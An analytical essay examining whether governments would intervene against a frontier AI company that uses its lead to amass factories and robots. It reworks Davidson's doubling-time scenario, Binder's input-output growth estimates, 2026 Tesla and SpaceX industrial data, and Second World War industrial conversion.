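# Why governments might intervene against an AI company that gains industrial power

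## The argument in outline

The world's leading AI company might one day use its lead to build or buy factories, robots, power plants and chip plants on a scale that only states have commanded until now. Because such industry can make weapons as well as cars, a government would have a security reason to stop, control or absorb the company, regardless of any concerns about its prices or products.

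Tom Davidson works at Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the world might handle the arrival of very advanced AI. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (August 2025) is mostly about countries, but in a short appendix Davidson considers a single company. Its government, Davidson writes, "would have very strong national security reasons to intervene", because the company would be gaining industrial strength that it could convert into military power. Davidson treats this as obvious, putting it in brackets and opening with "of course", without elaborating. The claim may well be right, but it relies on a good deal of economics, military history and political theory.

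In Davidson's scenario, a company first gains a monopoly on the most capable AI, perhaps because its AI speeds up its own research. It protects the monopoly by buying most of the world's AI chips, lobbying for favourable rules or even sabotaging rivals. It then has to acquire more than half of the world's factories and machines before a competitor catches up. Davidson roughly estimates that this would require machinery that could double in quantity about every month. He called the scenario "plausible" but "unlikely". A note added later raises the odds somewhat, and in the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* Davidson said he would still bet against the company.

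A company would need half of the world's machinery to outgrow everybody else, but a government would start to worry long before that. A firm with as much heavy industry as a mid-sized European country, all under one management and able to expand quickly, would already be something new. So low odds of Davidson's full scenario don't imply equally low odds that the security question comes up.

### Terms

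A frontier AI company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, develops AI models that are among the most capable in the world. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the cognitive work people do, at a competitive cost. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Damon Binder (2026) describes it as a system that people could give a task, as they would a skilled employee, and expect competent work back.

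An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI ability caused by AI doing the research that improves AI. Better systems find better algorithms, which make better systems, and this loop can in principle continue without new chips. It slows down unless each doubling of research effort brings at least a doubling of performance, many times in a row. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, put the chance of an accelerating loop at roughly even.

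An industrial explosion is the physical counterpart, a rapid rise in output caused by robots and automated factories building more robots and factories. This increases the stock of physical capital, meaning the factories, machines, robots, power plants and other equipment used in production. MacAskill and Moorhouse explain that earlier growth in the number of machines didn't cause such an explosion because every machine needed people to run and mend it, so adding machines eventually led to a shortage of workers. If AI and dexterous robots could replace nearly all skilled labour, industry could manufacture its own workforce, and a shortage of workers would no longer limit growth.

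By December 2026 AI systems had proved long-open mathematical theorems and, Binder reports, researchers at the frontier AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code. Robots were far behind. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR, 2026) counted a record 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025. According to Counterpoint Research figures in HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* (2026), just over 38,000 humanoid robots were shipped in the first nine months of 2026, and most of the recent growth came from theme parks, shops and other public venues.

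### Four links

The argument is that a company with a lead in AI could use it to gain industrial power, and could then use that power to make arms. Governments might see this as a threat and intervene. Any of these steps can fail while the others hold.

**From an AI lead to industry.** The company has to turn its lead in AI into industrial capacity while the lead lasts. That takes money, energy, sites and machine tools, and probably the help of firms that already know how to make difficult things. Meanwhile, technological diffusion erodes the lead, as the technology spreads to others through sale, copying, hiring or theft. Davidson thinks diffusion would be less of a problem for a company than for a country, because a country contains many firms eager to sell what they have, whereas a single company can decide which deals to refuse.

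Davidson's own picture of how AI would enter manufacturing counts against this. He imagines American AI systems telling workers in Germany how to use existing German factories to build better robots. The robots would then be in Germany, and if several AI companies were competing to give the advice, German firms might keep most of the profit too. An AI company in that position would be acting as a consultant. For the link to hold, it would have to own or control the plants, and Davidson leaves open whether AI companies could buy enough of them over time.

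**From industry to arms.** Factories are at first only latent military power, meaning industry, skills and resources that somebody could turn into armed force but has not. In *Wealth and Power*, a chapter of *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), John Mearsheimer makes the same distinction between latent and actual military power in states. His example is Japan, which has a large and wealthy economy but is not a great power because its military is small. Turning latent power into armed force requires conversion, which means switching civilian production to military production, and then people who can organise and use the military equipment.

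According to *Military Power Potential*, a Cold War encyclopedia article, a nation needs three things to build military power. It needs economic capacity, the motivation to divert resources to military use, and the administrative competence to do it well, and even with all three, mobilisation takes time. A company might have ample economic capacity but lack the other two. Its managers may not want to make weapons, and its shareholders and staff may object.

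The company would also lack people. Mearsheimer holds that a state with a small population cannot be a great power, because it can raise neither a big army nor great wealth. No company comes close to meeting that standard. Binder's argument implies that automation removes the requirement. An automated economy would need no workers in its arms plants and ever fewer soldiers to use the weapons, so a small state with such an economy could field more firepower than a populous one without it. Binder is writing about states, but the reasoning also applies to a company. This matters because if armed force still needs large numbers of loyal humans, a company with enormous factories remains a supplier to whoever has the soldiers.

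**From arms to a perceived threat.** Whom a government fears depends on more than capacity. In *Testing theories of alliance formation*, Stephen Walt (1988) argues that states ally against the most threatening state, not necessarily the most powerful, and that threat depends on power, geographic proximity, offensive capability and perceived intentions. He points out that in 1950 the United States produced about 40% of gross world product and the Soviet Union 13.5%. If states simply opposed the strongest, America's allies would have sided with the Soviet Union.

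Walt's theory is about states, so it applies only loosely to a company. An industrial AI company would rate high on proximity, since much of it would be inside the home country. Its intentions would be debatable, and it could try to ease concerns about them, for instance by letting officials inspect its plants. But governments sometimes fear latent power alone. Mearsheimer recalls that American leaders worried about Soviet economic growth and were alarmed by the Sputnik satellite in 1957, because they saw both as signs of what the Soviet Union might later become.

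A home government has a further reason for alarm, which theories about rival states leave out. In *Politics as a Vocation*, the German sociologist Max Weber (1919) defined the state as the community that successfully claims a monopoly on legitimate force in its own territory. Others may use force only as far as the state permits. This definition allows for armed guards and weapons makers, since they operate with the state's permission. But the state's claim must succeed, and a company able to raise an army could put the monopoly in doubt without breaking any law if the state could not enforce a refusal of permission.

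Weber argues that the modern state began when monarchs took the means of administration, warfare and finance from the people who held them in their own right. A government that seized an AI company with industrial power would be doing much the same thing.

**From the threat to intervention.** A government that has a reason to intervene won't necessarily do so. It has to notice the threat in time, have the legal authority and practical strength to act, and expect to be better off afterwards. Davidson expects the company to fight back by lobbying, contesting antitrust cases in court, and making the government too reliant on its services to risk a break.

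Intervention also covers a wide range of measures. The most extreme is nationalization, the transfer of a private company to state ownership. A milder form is soft nationalization, in which state control grows through contracts, rules, oversight or part ownership. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a 2026 essay in The Cairo Review, argues that the United States would most likely intervene in stages, starting with reporting and testing and nationalizing outright only after milder measures had failed or a crisis had struck. The essay names four triggers that could lead Washington to take stronger measures: a model with dangerous abilities, a major advance that officials learn of too late, military dependence on AI models, and a shock from abroad such as a Chinese breakthrough. None of these triggers involves factories, and neither did the dispute that prompted the essay, in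 which Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over the permitted uses of a model. Such episodes are good evidence that a government will act against a frontier AI company, but only indirect evidence of how it would treat one with industrial power.

The links also need not happen in order. A government can act on a forecast, before the company has converted a single factory, if it believes that the rest will follow and that acting later will be harder. Officials' beliefs about the speed of an industrial explosion may therefore matter as much as its actual speed.

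### Rich, relied upon, or armed

This argument requires distinctions that much writing on the power of technology companies does not make. Ian Bremmer, in *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?*, argues that a handful of firms have enough power to take control of societies, economies and even national security away from states. His claim covers at least three different situations.

A company's wealth matters to the security argument mainly because it can pay for factories. Lucía Bosoer's *Between retreat and return* notes that Nvidia, Alphabet, Apple, Microsoft and Amazon were each worth between $2.6 trillion and $4.5 trillion in early 2026, and that the market value of the largest technology firms exceeds the GDP of several countries. This common comparison is somewhat misleading, since market value is the price of owning a firm and GDP is what a country produces in a year. A high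 market value also does not, by itself, enable a company to hold territory.

A state, and in particular its armed forces, can also depend on a company. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together held 65% of the world cloud computing market in 2024, by Bosoer's figures. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describe a hybrid form of sovereignty, in which states still legislate but often govern through corporate intermediaries. A company in this position has power because it can refuse to provide its services. Anthropic had this power in 2026, without any heavy industry, because its Claude models were already in use in classified settings. A government that depends on a company in this way wants assured access or a second supplier.

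Last, a company might be able to field its own armed force. It would need weapons, people or machines to operate them, a chain of command, and some protection against a state that tried to cut off its power, money or supplies. An ordinary arms manufacturer has only the weapons, and it sells them under licence to governments. No frontier AI company has such a force in 2026. Davidson's remark concerns a company that could build one by converting its industry, so Weber's definition is much more directly relevant to it than to the cloud providers.

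These forms of power can reinforce one another. A rich company can buy plants, and a government will find it awkward to move against a company that its armed forces rely on. But evidence about one form of power is weak evidence about another, and Bosoer, who takes corporate power seriously, still finds no clear sign that the state is in retreat. Governments that noticed their dependence on foreign technology firms have responded by demanding more control over digital infrastructure. The United States is among the few that have not, and Bosoer suggests this is because most of these firms are American.

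### Home and foreign governments

That exception shows why the company's nationality matters. The home government, whose laws govern the company, can use courts, regulators, contracts and, as a last resort, police. But a heavy-handed takeover might wreck the company's factories, which add to the nation's latent military power as long as the government can command them in an emergency. The government therefore wants to keep the company both strong and obedient, and these aims can conflict.

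A foreign government faces the danger without getting the benefit. It may not care much whether the company obeys its home state, and could even find an obedient company more alarming. According to the Cairo Review essay, if Washington treats frontier AI as an asset to deny to China, Beijing will read every tie between an American AI company and the government as evidence of containment. A measure that reassures officials in Washington could therefore alarm officials in Beijing. Some foreign governments also have direct power over the company's operations. If the new factories are in Germany, as in Davidson's example, the German state can tax, regulate or close them.

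Davidson's essay deliberately leaves out the possibility that foreign states would use force to stop a rival from pulling ahead. In the LessWrong discussion, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace objected that it also overlooks nuclear deterrence. He wrote that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States cannot dominate either because both could respond with nuclear weapons. Davidson agreed that this was an oversight, but replied that a large enough economic lead would probably bring technology able to disarm a nuclear opponent. Until such technology existed, nuclear-armed foreign states would have some reason to stay calm about an industrial AI company. States without nuclear weapons would have much less reason, and the home government would have almost none, because it could hardly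 threaten a nuclear strike on factories in its own territory.

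## How an AI company could gain industrial capacity

Davidson's company scenario for Forethought is the most explicit account of how an AI company could gain industrial capacity, and its numbers are simple enough to rework.

### A monopoly on AI

The company begins by automating its AI research before its rivals do, which quickly gives it better algorithms. This lead won't last, because rivals will automate their research too, so the company has to use it to gain a more durable advantage, most obviously in computing power. A company with far better demonstrations attracts more investment, and one with better algorithms gets more work out of each chip, so it can afford to pay more per chip. Either advantage could let it acquire the vast majority of AI chips, leaving rivals who later found the same algorithms with little to run them on. Davidson also suggests that the company could hold rivals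 back through lobbying or cyberattacks.

If this works, the company would control close to 100% of the world's cognitive labour, adjusted for quality. The adjustment matters because billions of people would still be thinking, but Davidson assumes that their thinking would add little to what the AI could do. The company would not yet control much of the economy, because other people would still own nearly all the factories that could build what the AI designs, such as turbines.

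### The race against the calendar

The company can't simply buy most of the world's machines. Davidson puts the world's productive physical capital at about $400 trillion. Buying half of it would take two centuries at $1 trillion a year, which is more than the US government spends on physical capital.

So the company has to use machines to build more machines. Davidson makes what he calls a generous assumption, that the company acquires $1 trillion of physical capital and then has nine months before a rival automates AI research, gathers a similar number of chips and ends the monopoly. If the company's capital doubles every month, it grows 512-fold in that time, to $512 trillion, compared with about $400 trillion for everyone else.

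Growing from $1 trillion to $400 trillion takes about 8.6 doublings, so the outcome depends mostly on the doubling time. When Davidson wrote the scenario, he expected physical capital to double in about a year once AGI existed. At that rate, the company would have only $1.7 trillion when its nine-month monopoly ended, less than half a percent of what the others own.

| Doubling time | Company's capital after nine months | Time to pass $400 trillion |
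|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $512 trillion | 8.6 months |
| 3 months | $8 trillion | 2.2 years |
| 6 months | $2.8 trillion | 4.3 years |
| 1 year | $1.7 trillion | 8.6 years |
| 2 years | $1.3 trillion | 17 years |

A larger starting stock doesn't make slow doubling times workable. With a one-year doubling time, the company would have to start with about $238 trillion of machinery to pass $400 trillion in nine months, and a company that already owned that much would have little need to race anyone.

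In a correction added to the Forethought essay, Davidson writes that his analysis should have started with the AI that exists just after a software intelligence explosion, one driven by better algorithms alone, rather than with AGI. A rival that reaches AGI while the leader's AI is still improving rapidly remains behind, and the two have similar AI only once the leader's progress has slowed. That gives the company longer to experiment with robots and far more capable AI to design them with, so a one-month doubling time looks less far-fetched.

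The correction doesn't include a new doubling time. How much weight it deserves depends on how engineers learn to make things. In the original calculation, Davidson in effect assumed that they learn mainly by making more things. If so, the rest of the world, with far more factories, would also learn faster, and clever AI would not help the company much. If instead a much smarter AI can learn more from each robot it builds, the company's small stock matters less. Nobody has tested this, because no such AI has yet run a factory.

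### How fast machines could build machines

The one-year figure comes from Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note that Davidson and his colleague Rose Hadshar wrote three months before the company scenario. They divide an industrial explosion into three stages.

The first stage is AI-directed human labour. Workers would wear phones or other sensors so that an AI could watch them and give constant advice. The AI would also reorganise whole factories and coordinate large projects. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold. Output would double if all workers performed like the best ones, triple if all firms ran like the best firms, and double again if office workers moved into manual jobs, which makes a factor of 12 that they round to 10. This estimate is probably too high. Some of the best firms are productive because they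 have better equipment, which advice can't supply, and twice as many manual workers would need more machines. The stage could come quickly because it needs no new robots, but it would mostly benefit existing employers of manual workers, and AI companies employ very few.

The next stage is fully autonomous factories. An array of machines would make parts for one another until the whole array had reproduced, though no single robot would copy itself. The last stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build things very quickly because small objects take less time to make. Davidson and Hadshar use biology to set an upper limit on how fast machines could reproduce. Fruit fly populations can double in days, and rat populations in about six weeks. The company Davidson describes would need its factories to double in slightly under six weeks.

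The note estimates the initial doubling time of autonomous factories in two ways. The simpler method treats manufacturing as one big factory that makes factories. Dividing the value of its physical capital by the value it adds each year gives the number of years it would need to produce its own worth in new capital. (A table in the note has this fraction upside down, but the worked examples have it right.) For US manufacturing in 2022, the note uses Bureau of Economic Analysis figures of $5.4 trillion in capital and $2.6 trillion in value added, which give a doubling time of about two years. The note misprints both figures as billions, but this doesn't affect the ratio.

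By the corrected figures, Davidson's company, with $1 trillion of physical capital, would own nearly a fifth as much as all of US manufacturing before its first doubling. If its capital doubled every year, it would match the whole sector in about two and a half years. It would still be far from outgrowing the world, but it would already own more industry than any government is used to seeing one private company own.

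Davidson and Hadshar then adjust the two-year estimate. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, and the ratio leaves out human labour, which makes up very roughly half the cost of producing physical capital. But autonomous factories could run day and night, and better management by AI might cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four. They settle on a doubling time of about a year or less.

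Their other method is to estimate how soon a robot would earn back its cost. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked around the clock at twice the average worker's pace would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. Binder gets six weeks from a similar calculation, with a $30,000 robot that replaces one worker at $30 an hour.

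The time a robot takes to pay for itself understates the time needed to produce another one. The price of a robot today includes only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it, because the manufacturer spreads that cost over perhaps ten years of production. If the number of robots had to double every year, each new factory would have to pay for itself in one year instead of ten, which would make the factory's share of the cost ten times larger. Factories also usually take one to two years to build, and building them in weeks would cost much more, if it were possible at all. These corrections raise the five-month estimate to one to two years, though replacing expensive engineers with cheap AI labour might bring it back down to about a year.

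The estimate is less firm than "about a year" suggests. At the end of the same appendix, Davidson and Hadshar describe initial doubling times as likely to be "on the order of a few years". The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. Stocks of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all doubled in about two years, with human workers and strong demand.

### Learning by making

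Doubling times should shorten as manufacturers gain experience. Economists describe this with a learning curve, which shows how far costs fall each time total production doubles. For the economy as a whole, production has to double about three times to halve costs. The research Forethought collected gives 1 to 2.5 doublings for hardware and 2 to 10 for energy. Computer chips improved far faster, but they are an exception. The only figure for robots is one doubling, from the investment firm ARK Invest, which doesn't publish its raw data. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that the stock of robots will probably double between one and five times before its growth rate doubles.

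Learning on this scale would considerably shorten the time the company needs. Suppose that it starts with $1 trillion and a one-year doubling time. Without learning, it needs 8.6 years to pass $400 trillion. If its growth rate doubles with every five doublings of its stock, it needs about 5 years. With three doublings it needs 3.7 years, and with one it needs 1.4. (If the growth rate doubles every *k* doublings, the time in years is *k*(1 − 2^(−8.6/*k*)) / ln 2.) All of these times are longer than nine months. To pass $400 trillion in nine months, the company would have to begin with a doubling time of about six months on the fastest of these curves, or about two and a half months on the three-doubling curve, which is the one for the whole economy.

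Even this is too favorable to the company. A learning curve relates a product's cost to the total amount that anyone has ever made. Relatively few robots have been made, so one company could double the total quickly. But the world has been making machine tools, transformers and cement plants for generations. A company with one four-hundredth of the world's capital would add almost nothing to that experience in its first few doublings, so those goods would get cheaper only late in its growth.

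### Binder's whole-economy estimate

A single ratio for manufacturing also leaves out the industries that supply factories with electricity, ore and transport. Those industries have capital of their own and would have to double as well. Binder accounts for this with input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950. His projection was accurate to within a couple of percentage points.

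The American tables for 2017 cover 402 industries, and companion tables record the equipment and buildings that each industry holds. Binder replaces the human workers with robots and computer chips, which the economy also produces. He then uses a method developed by the mathematician John von Neumann to find the fastest rate at which all the industries could grow together.

In textbook form, let *x* be the list of what all the industries produce, *A* the inputs that each uses up per unit of output (including worn-out equipment), and *B* the capital that each needs per unit of output. If the economy grows at a steady rate *g* and consumes nothing, then

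*x* = *Ax* + *gBx*,

which just means that industry either uses up its output or adds it to the stock of capital. With one industry this is easy to solve. Suppose that a dollar of output uses up 50 cents' worth of inputs and needs 70 cents' worth of capital. Then *g* is 0.5 divided by 0.7, or about 71% a year, and output doubles in just under a year. With hundreds of industries the idea is the same, but a shortage in any essential one holds back the rest.

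Binder finds that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year, and that data for other rich countries give similar results. Robots and chips are such a small part of the total that making them ten times as expensive hardly changes the doubling time. Even with construction delays, output would double in well under two years. An economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months, and one that gave up fossil fuels would take closer to two years at today's costs. Current economies grow much more slowly, partly because they lack workers and partly because people consume about four-fifths of output.

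This estimate agrees well with Davidson and Hadshar's, but the two aren't fully independent. Both are based on data from the Bureau of Economic Analysis. In Forethought's note, Davidson and Hadshar also thank Binder for suggesting the comparison of capital with value added. Both estimates describe an economy in which automation is already complete.

Getting there would take longer. Binder models the build-out from today's economy with a simpler, 71-sector version, in which overall production takes several years to double for the first time. Electricity generation takes about four years to double and then two more to double again. Robot production grows from almost nothing to tens of millions of units within a few years, but at first there are few robots and not enough machine tools to make more. Investors bid against one another for machinery and construction workers, and the prices of physical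 goods rise.

For a company in the position Davidson describes, the build-out matters more than the eventual growth rate, because its nine months would fall almost entirely within the period of shortages. Unlike the economy as a whole, a single company can grow faster than its suppliers by outbidding their other customers. But if it tried to double a trillion dollars of equipment in a month, it would soon buy everything its suppliers had to sell. After that, it could grow only as fast as they did, unless it had learned to do their work itself.

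### What could break the link

Davidson's own biggest doubt concerns technological diffusion. In the Forethought essay, he points out that OpenAI's announcement of o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, was enough to make similar systems much easier to build. The Chinese developer DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques. Customers who pay to use a model can train their own models on its answers, and anyone who gets hold of a robot can take it apart to learn how it works.

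An AI company would need a trillion dollars' worth of equipment to gain industrial capacity, and it would earn the money by selling AI. But the more it sells, the more its customers and rivals learn. It could keep its best models for its own factories and sell the second-best, though these would still have to beat whatever competitors offered. It could also refuse to sell AI at all if investors paid for the equipment, which they might do if they believed in the plan and thought the government would allow it.

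Binder uses "diffusion" differently, to mean the lag between a technology working and people using it everywhere. He argues that this lag could delay an industrial explosion by a few years but could not stop it. That is a reasonable answer to whether the explosion happens at all, but a delay of a few years would be fatal for a company with a temporary monopoly.

Most of the world's factories and manual workers are also outside the United States, so Davidson expects most manufacturing after AGI to take place in other countries, even if American companies lead in AI. This pattern would tend to persist because each generation of robots would be built where the last one was working. An American AI company could still own plants abroad, but that would give the host governments some leverage over it. Some suppliers would be hard to replace because a competitor would first have to rediscover everything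 they have learned. Davidson's example is ASML, the Dutch company whose lithography machines print the most advanced chips.

Competition between AI companies would make it harder for any of them to gain industrial capacity, even if none lost its secrets. A monopolist could use the profits from its advice to buy out the factory owners. If several companies competed to sell advice, as in Davidson's German example, the owners would keep most of the gains and have no reason to sell. As of December 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell frontier models, so no company has the monopoly that the scenario starts with.

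Building also takes time, although determined companies can be quick. *Tesla's Optimus Ramps Up* (Zhou, 2026) describes a robot factory in Texas that went from a newly cleared site in late March 2026 to a mostly complete steel frame by September. That is fast by ordinary standards, but it took two-thirds of Davidson's nine months, and the building still had no production line.

Finally, most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much, as Davidson acknowledges. Binder thinks they have mostly avoided the question. His main example is a Nobel laureate's widely cited estimate that AI would add about 1% to US GDP over a decade, which he says is essentially based on AI never improving beyond its 2023 abilities. That criticism is fair, and AI has since moved well past those abilities. But economists have other arguments. Services that people want from other people, such as childcare, get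 relatively more expensive as goods get cheaper, which holds down GDP growth. New ideas may also become harder to find.

Binder replies that he is measuring physical output, not GDP, and that his calculation assumes no new research, so the two sides may disagree less than it seems. Because prices would collapse for anything that machines could make, GDP could grow modestly even while the number of factories doubled every year. A government worried about what factories can make would care about the number of factories. The two sides still disagree about whether AI will soon be able to do nearly all physical work. Binder argues that if AI can't do a few tasks, workers from every other job can move into them. With one task in 20 left to humans, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of people.

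### What AI companies own in 2026

The closest thing to an industrial AI company today is the group of firms that Elon Musk runs. In February 2026 SpaceX, the rocket and satellite company, merged with xAI, which develops the Grok models. SpaceX develops its Starship rocket at Starbase in Texas and makes equipment for its Starlink satellite internet service in Bastrop, near Austin. It also has a plant there for chip research and packaging, the step that turns finished chips into usable components. A 2025 announcement by the Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Announces Texas Semiconductor Innovation Fund Grant To SpaceX*, put the cost of expanding that plant at more than $280 million.

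Terafab, a chip plant in Grimes County, Texas, is far more ambitious. *Governor Abbott Announces SpaceX Expansion In Grimes County* (Office of the Texas Governor, 2026) put the cost of the first phase at more than $16.8 billion and said it would create 3,000 jobs and receive a $30 million state grant. The planned 100 million square feet would cover more than nine square kilometres. In June, *Musk's Terafab Scores 18 Year Intel Veteran As Foundry Manager* (Zafar, 2026) had described it as a $55 billion project, a figure that presumably covers more than the first phase. Work on the site began in early December, according to *SpaceX TeraFab breaks ground in Grimes County as construction permits advance* (Graves, 2026).

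Chipmakers normally produce processors and memory in separate plants and package them somewhere else. Terafab would do all of this in one place. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's massive Terafab chip-making facility starts to take shape* lists the intended uses as humanoid robots, driverless cars and data centres in space, all for Musk's own companies. If it works, these companies would make the chips for robots that might one day staff their factories, which is roughly the loop that Davidson and Hadshar describe. For now, SpaceX and Tesla are relying on outside know-how. They expect to use a manufacturing process from Intel, and the manager they hired to run the plant spent 18 years at Intel.

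Tesla, Musk's car company, has the larger existing industrial base. Tesla (2026) reported building 451,758 vehicles and installing 13.5 gigawatt-hours of energy storage in the second quarter. In its update for that quarter, Tesla also described preparing sites and buying equipment to make solar panels and semiconductors. Earlier in the year, it shut the production lines for two car models in Fremont, California, to make room for Optimus, its humanoid robot.

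Tesla's output of Optimus robots has grown quickly from a very low base. *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) cites a report by the news site The Information that Tesla went from a few dozen robots a week in the second quarter to several hundred a week in August. Managers wanted more than 1,000 a week by the end of the year and eventually about 20,000 a week. The Texas factory that Zhou describes has a long-term target of 10 million a year. *Tesla Starts Optimus Production Without Giving an Output Target* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that Tesla's October update gave no production target. The update described the work in Fremont only as an "Early Ramp".

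This isn't the kind of doubling time that Davidson's scenario needs, because people and outside suppliers are building the robots, and the robots contribute little. Lambert reports that Tesla uses most of them for testing, training and collecting data. The few that work in its factories do specific programmed tasks in supervised areas. The robots' hands break, and suppliers have struggled to maintain quality at higher volumes. Binder argues that hardware isn't holding robots back, since people have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and amputees have farmed and welded with simple two-pronged hooks. Tesla's trouble with hands suggests that hardware can still be a constraint, at least for a company that wants to make general-purpose robots cheaply by the million.

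In the autumn Musk tried to bring all of this into one company. Rao and Hoffman (2026), in *SpaceX and Tesla mega-merger under discussion*, reported on 21 October that he was arguing for a merger so that the two companies could cooperate more closely on chips, robots and software. Both companies disclosed in regulatory filings on 7 December that the talks had ended. Tesla's filing named valuation among the terms in dispute, and SpaceX's referred to "price and other terms". The newsletter writer Michael Parekh, on 8 December, and ABC News, in *SpaceX, Tesla end merger talks after failing to agree on valuation* (2026), both reported that the talks had collapsed over valuation.

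Price and shareholder control, rather than governments, stood in the way of a merger between SpaceX and Tesla. According to Parekh's *AI* (2026), SpaceX was worth nearly $1.8 trillion and Tesla about $1.6 trillion, and Tesla's shareholders were likely to want a premium of 20% or more. Musk controls most of the votes at SpaceX but only about 20% at Tesla, so he couldn't order the two to merge. Parekh guesses that he will now try to combine the businesses piece by piece, perhaps starting with Optimus and Terafab. The company Davidson describes is supposed to buy up industry on a much larger scale in a matter of months, so it would have to negotiate many deals like this one.

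These companies also have much less physical capital than their share prices suggest. The first phase of Terafab is equivalent to about one-sixtieth of the $1 trillion of physical capital that Davidson's company starts with. Still, Musk's firms have more of the right kind of industry than their AI competitors. Google designs its own AI chips but relies on outside manufacturers, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, to make them. Its sister company Waymo installs its driverless technology in cars that other companies build. Google also owns data centres around the world, which are expensive physical capital but can't make more data centres. Google would have to buy or build most of the heavy manufacturing that SpaceX and Tesla already have.

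## How industrial capacity becomes military power

SpaceX and Tesla factories make rockets, satellites, cars and batteries. Converting this kind of capacity into armed force takes more than putting a different product on the assembly line. A weapon needs a design, production tools, the right materials, usually an explosive, often sensors, and tests to show that it works. Once built, it needs an operator, a commander, and a steady supply of fuel, ammunition and spare parts.

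### The steps of conversion

General-purpose robot factories would help most with design and tooling. Capable AI could design a weapon to suit a company's existing machines and simulate thousands of versions before any were built. Tooling used to be slow because car plants relied on machines built to make one part. *Conversion for War* (Geschelin, 1942) reports that the connecting rod of an Allison aircraft engine took 93 operations to make, compared with 25 for a Cadillac's. A robot arm could be reprogrammed for a new job overnight. Stamping dies and moulds would still fit only one product, though robots could make those faster too.

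The supply of materials is harder to increase quickly. *Russia's secret drone math* (Vivdych, 2026) describes leaked documents from Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, about a carbon-fibre plant in Tatarstan. The plant could raise Russia's output of Shahed-type attack drones by 78%, but not until 2029. A company with a thousand idle robots would face the same wait unless it already owned a carbon-fibre plant or could outbid other buyers for the fibre.

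Explosives and propellants are probably the worst bottleneck for a company that makes cars or robots, because its plants can't make them. They require chemical works with their own equipment, permits and safety distances. Governments have run short of them too. In 1940 the US Army had about 98 million pounds of gunpowder, nearly half of it left over from the First World War (Gropman 1996, *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II*). The United States stopped making TNT in 1986, and the Army ordered a new plant only in 2024. The company would have to start from nothing, although robots could build such a plant faster and run it without endangering workers.

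A firm that makes driverless cars or humanoid robots already buys or builds cameras, motion sensors, navigation units and chips that recognise objects. Many of these would also work in a cheap guided weapon, although heat-seeking missiles and jam-resistant radios need specialised parts.

Testing takes time, so a company in a hurry will want to skip it. In 1943 a Senate committee under Harry Truman investigated a huge new aircraft engine factory at Lockland, near Cincinnati. Time's *Truman v. a Giant* reported that the committee accused the manufacturer, Wright, of passing defective material to the government. According to the Aircraft Engine Historical Society's *Case History of R-2600 Engine Project Lockland Investigation*, the Army Air Forces told Wright to run each engine for twice as long before delivery. Inspectors also had to trace three months' worth of engines already shipped. Simulation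 can replace some tests, but a company would still have to fire the weapon, and would want to do so unnoticed.

The remaining steps are operating, maintaining and commanding the force, which aren't manufacturing problems. AI might replace most drone pilots and vehicle crews, and robots could load trucks and repair equipment. But the people in charge also have to be confident that the force will obey them under attack, with its communications jammed and an enemy sending it false orders, and more factories would not give them that confidence.

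### The American car industry in the Second World War

The best-documented conversion of civilian industry to war production took place in the United States during the Second World War. The country started with an enormous civilian industry and very few weapons. By Gropman's figures, it made 4.7 million cars in 1937, 78% of the world's total, and only 3,100 aircraft. Carmakers built their last civilian car of the war on 10 February 1942. They went on to build more than half of the country's aircraft engines, a third of its machine guns, 80% of its tanks and tank parts, and all of the Army's trucks. Michiganology's *Arsenal of Democracy* puts the industry's wartime total at 4 million engines, 2.6 million trucks, 50,000 tanks and 27,000 aircraft. Both it and Hyde's history of the industry's war work, also titled *Arsenal of Democracy*, put the industry's share of American war production at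 about a fifth by value.

Smaller firms also converted to war production. The War Production Board's *Converting Industry* (1942) records a conference at which Paul Wooton, head of an association of trade-paper editors, described one company that had switched from orange squeezers to gauges and another that had switched from electric egg poachers to percussion caps. International Silver, a tableware company, eventually made automatic rifles, shells and, at its peak, 3 million gasoline bombs a month.

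American factories built 921 warplanes in 1939 and 96,318 in 1944, according to Smithsonian magazine's *300,000 Airplanes*, so annual output doubled about every nine months. This doesn't show that a whole industrial base can double that fast, because warplanes were a single product that drew labour, metal and machine tools from the rest of the economy.

Ford's Willow Run plant in Michigan shows how long it can take to reach volume production. Ford agreed to mass-produce the B-24 Liberator, a four-engined bomber. Dutch Kindelberger, who ran a rival aircraft company, scoffed, "You can't expect a blacksmith to make a watch overnight." According to Assembly Magazine, which quotes him, a car of the time had 15,000 parts and a B-24 had 450,000. The dates below come mainly from *Chronology*, a timeline of the plant and the housing around it.

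| Date | Event | Months since construction began |
|---|---|---|
| April 1941 | Ford breaks ground | 0 |
| September 1942 | First bomber | 17 |
| February 1943 | Truman complains of "virtually no production" | 22 |
| August 1943 | Army Air Forces confront Ford over missed schedules | 28 |
| March 1944 | Production peaks | 35 |
| June 1945 | Last bomber | 50 |

The Evening Post's *Plane Production at New U.S. Plants* (1943) carried Truman's complaint alongside a more hopeful assessment from the Office of War Information, which said Willow Run was operating at a small fraction of its potential but might reach peak production within a year. In the spring of 1944, the plant was completing about one bomber an hour. The Henry Ford's *Willow Run Bomber Plant* gives a final total of 8,685 bombers, including 1,893 kits that other companies assembled.

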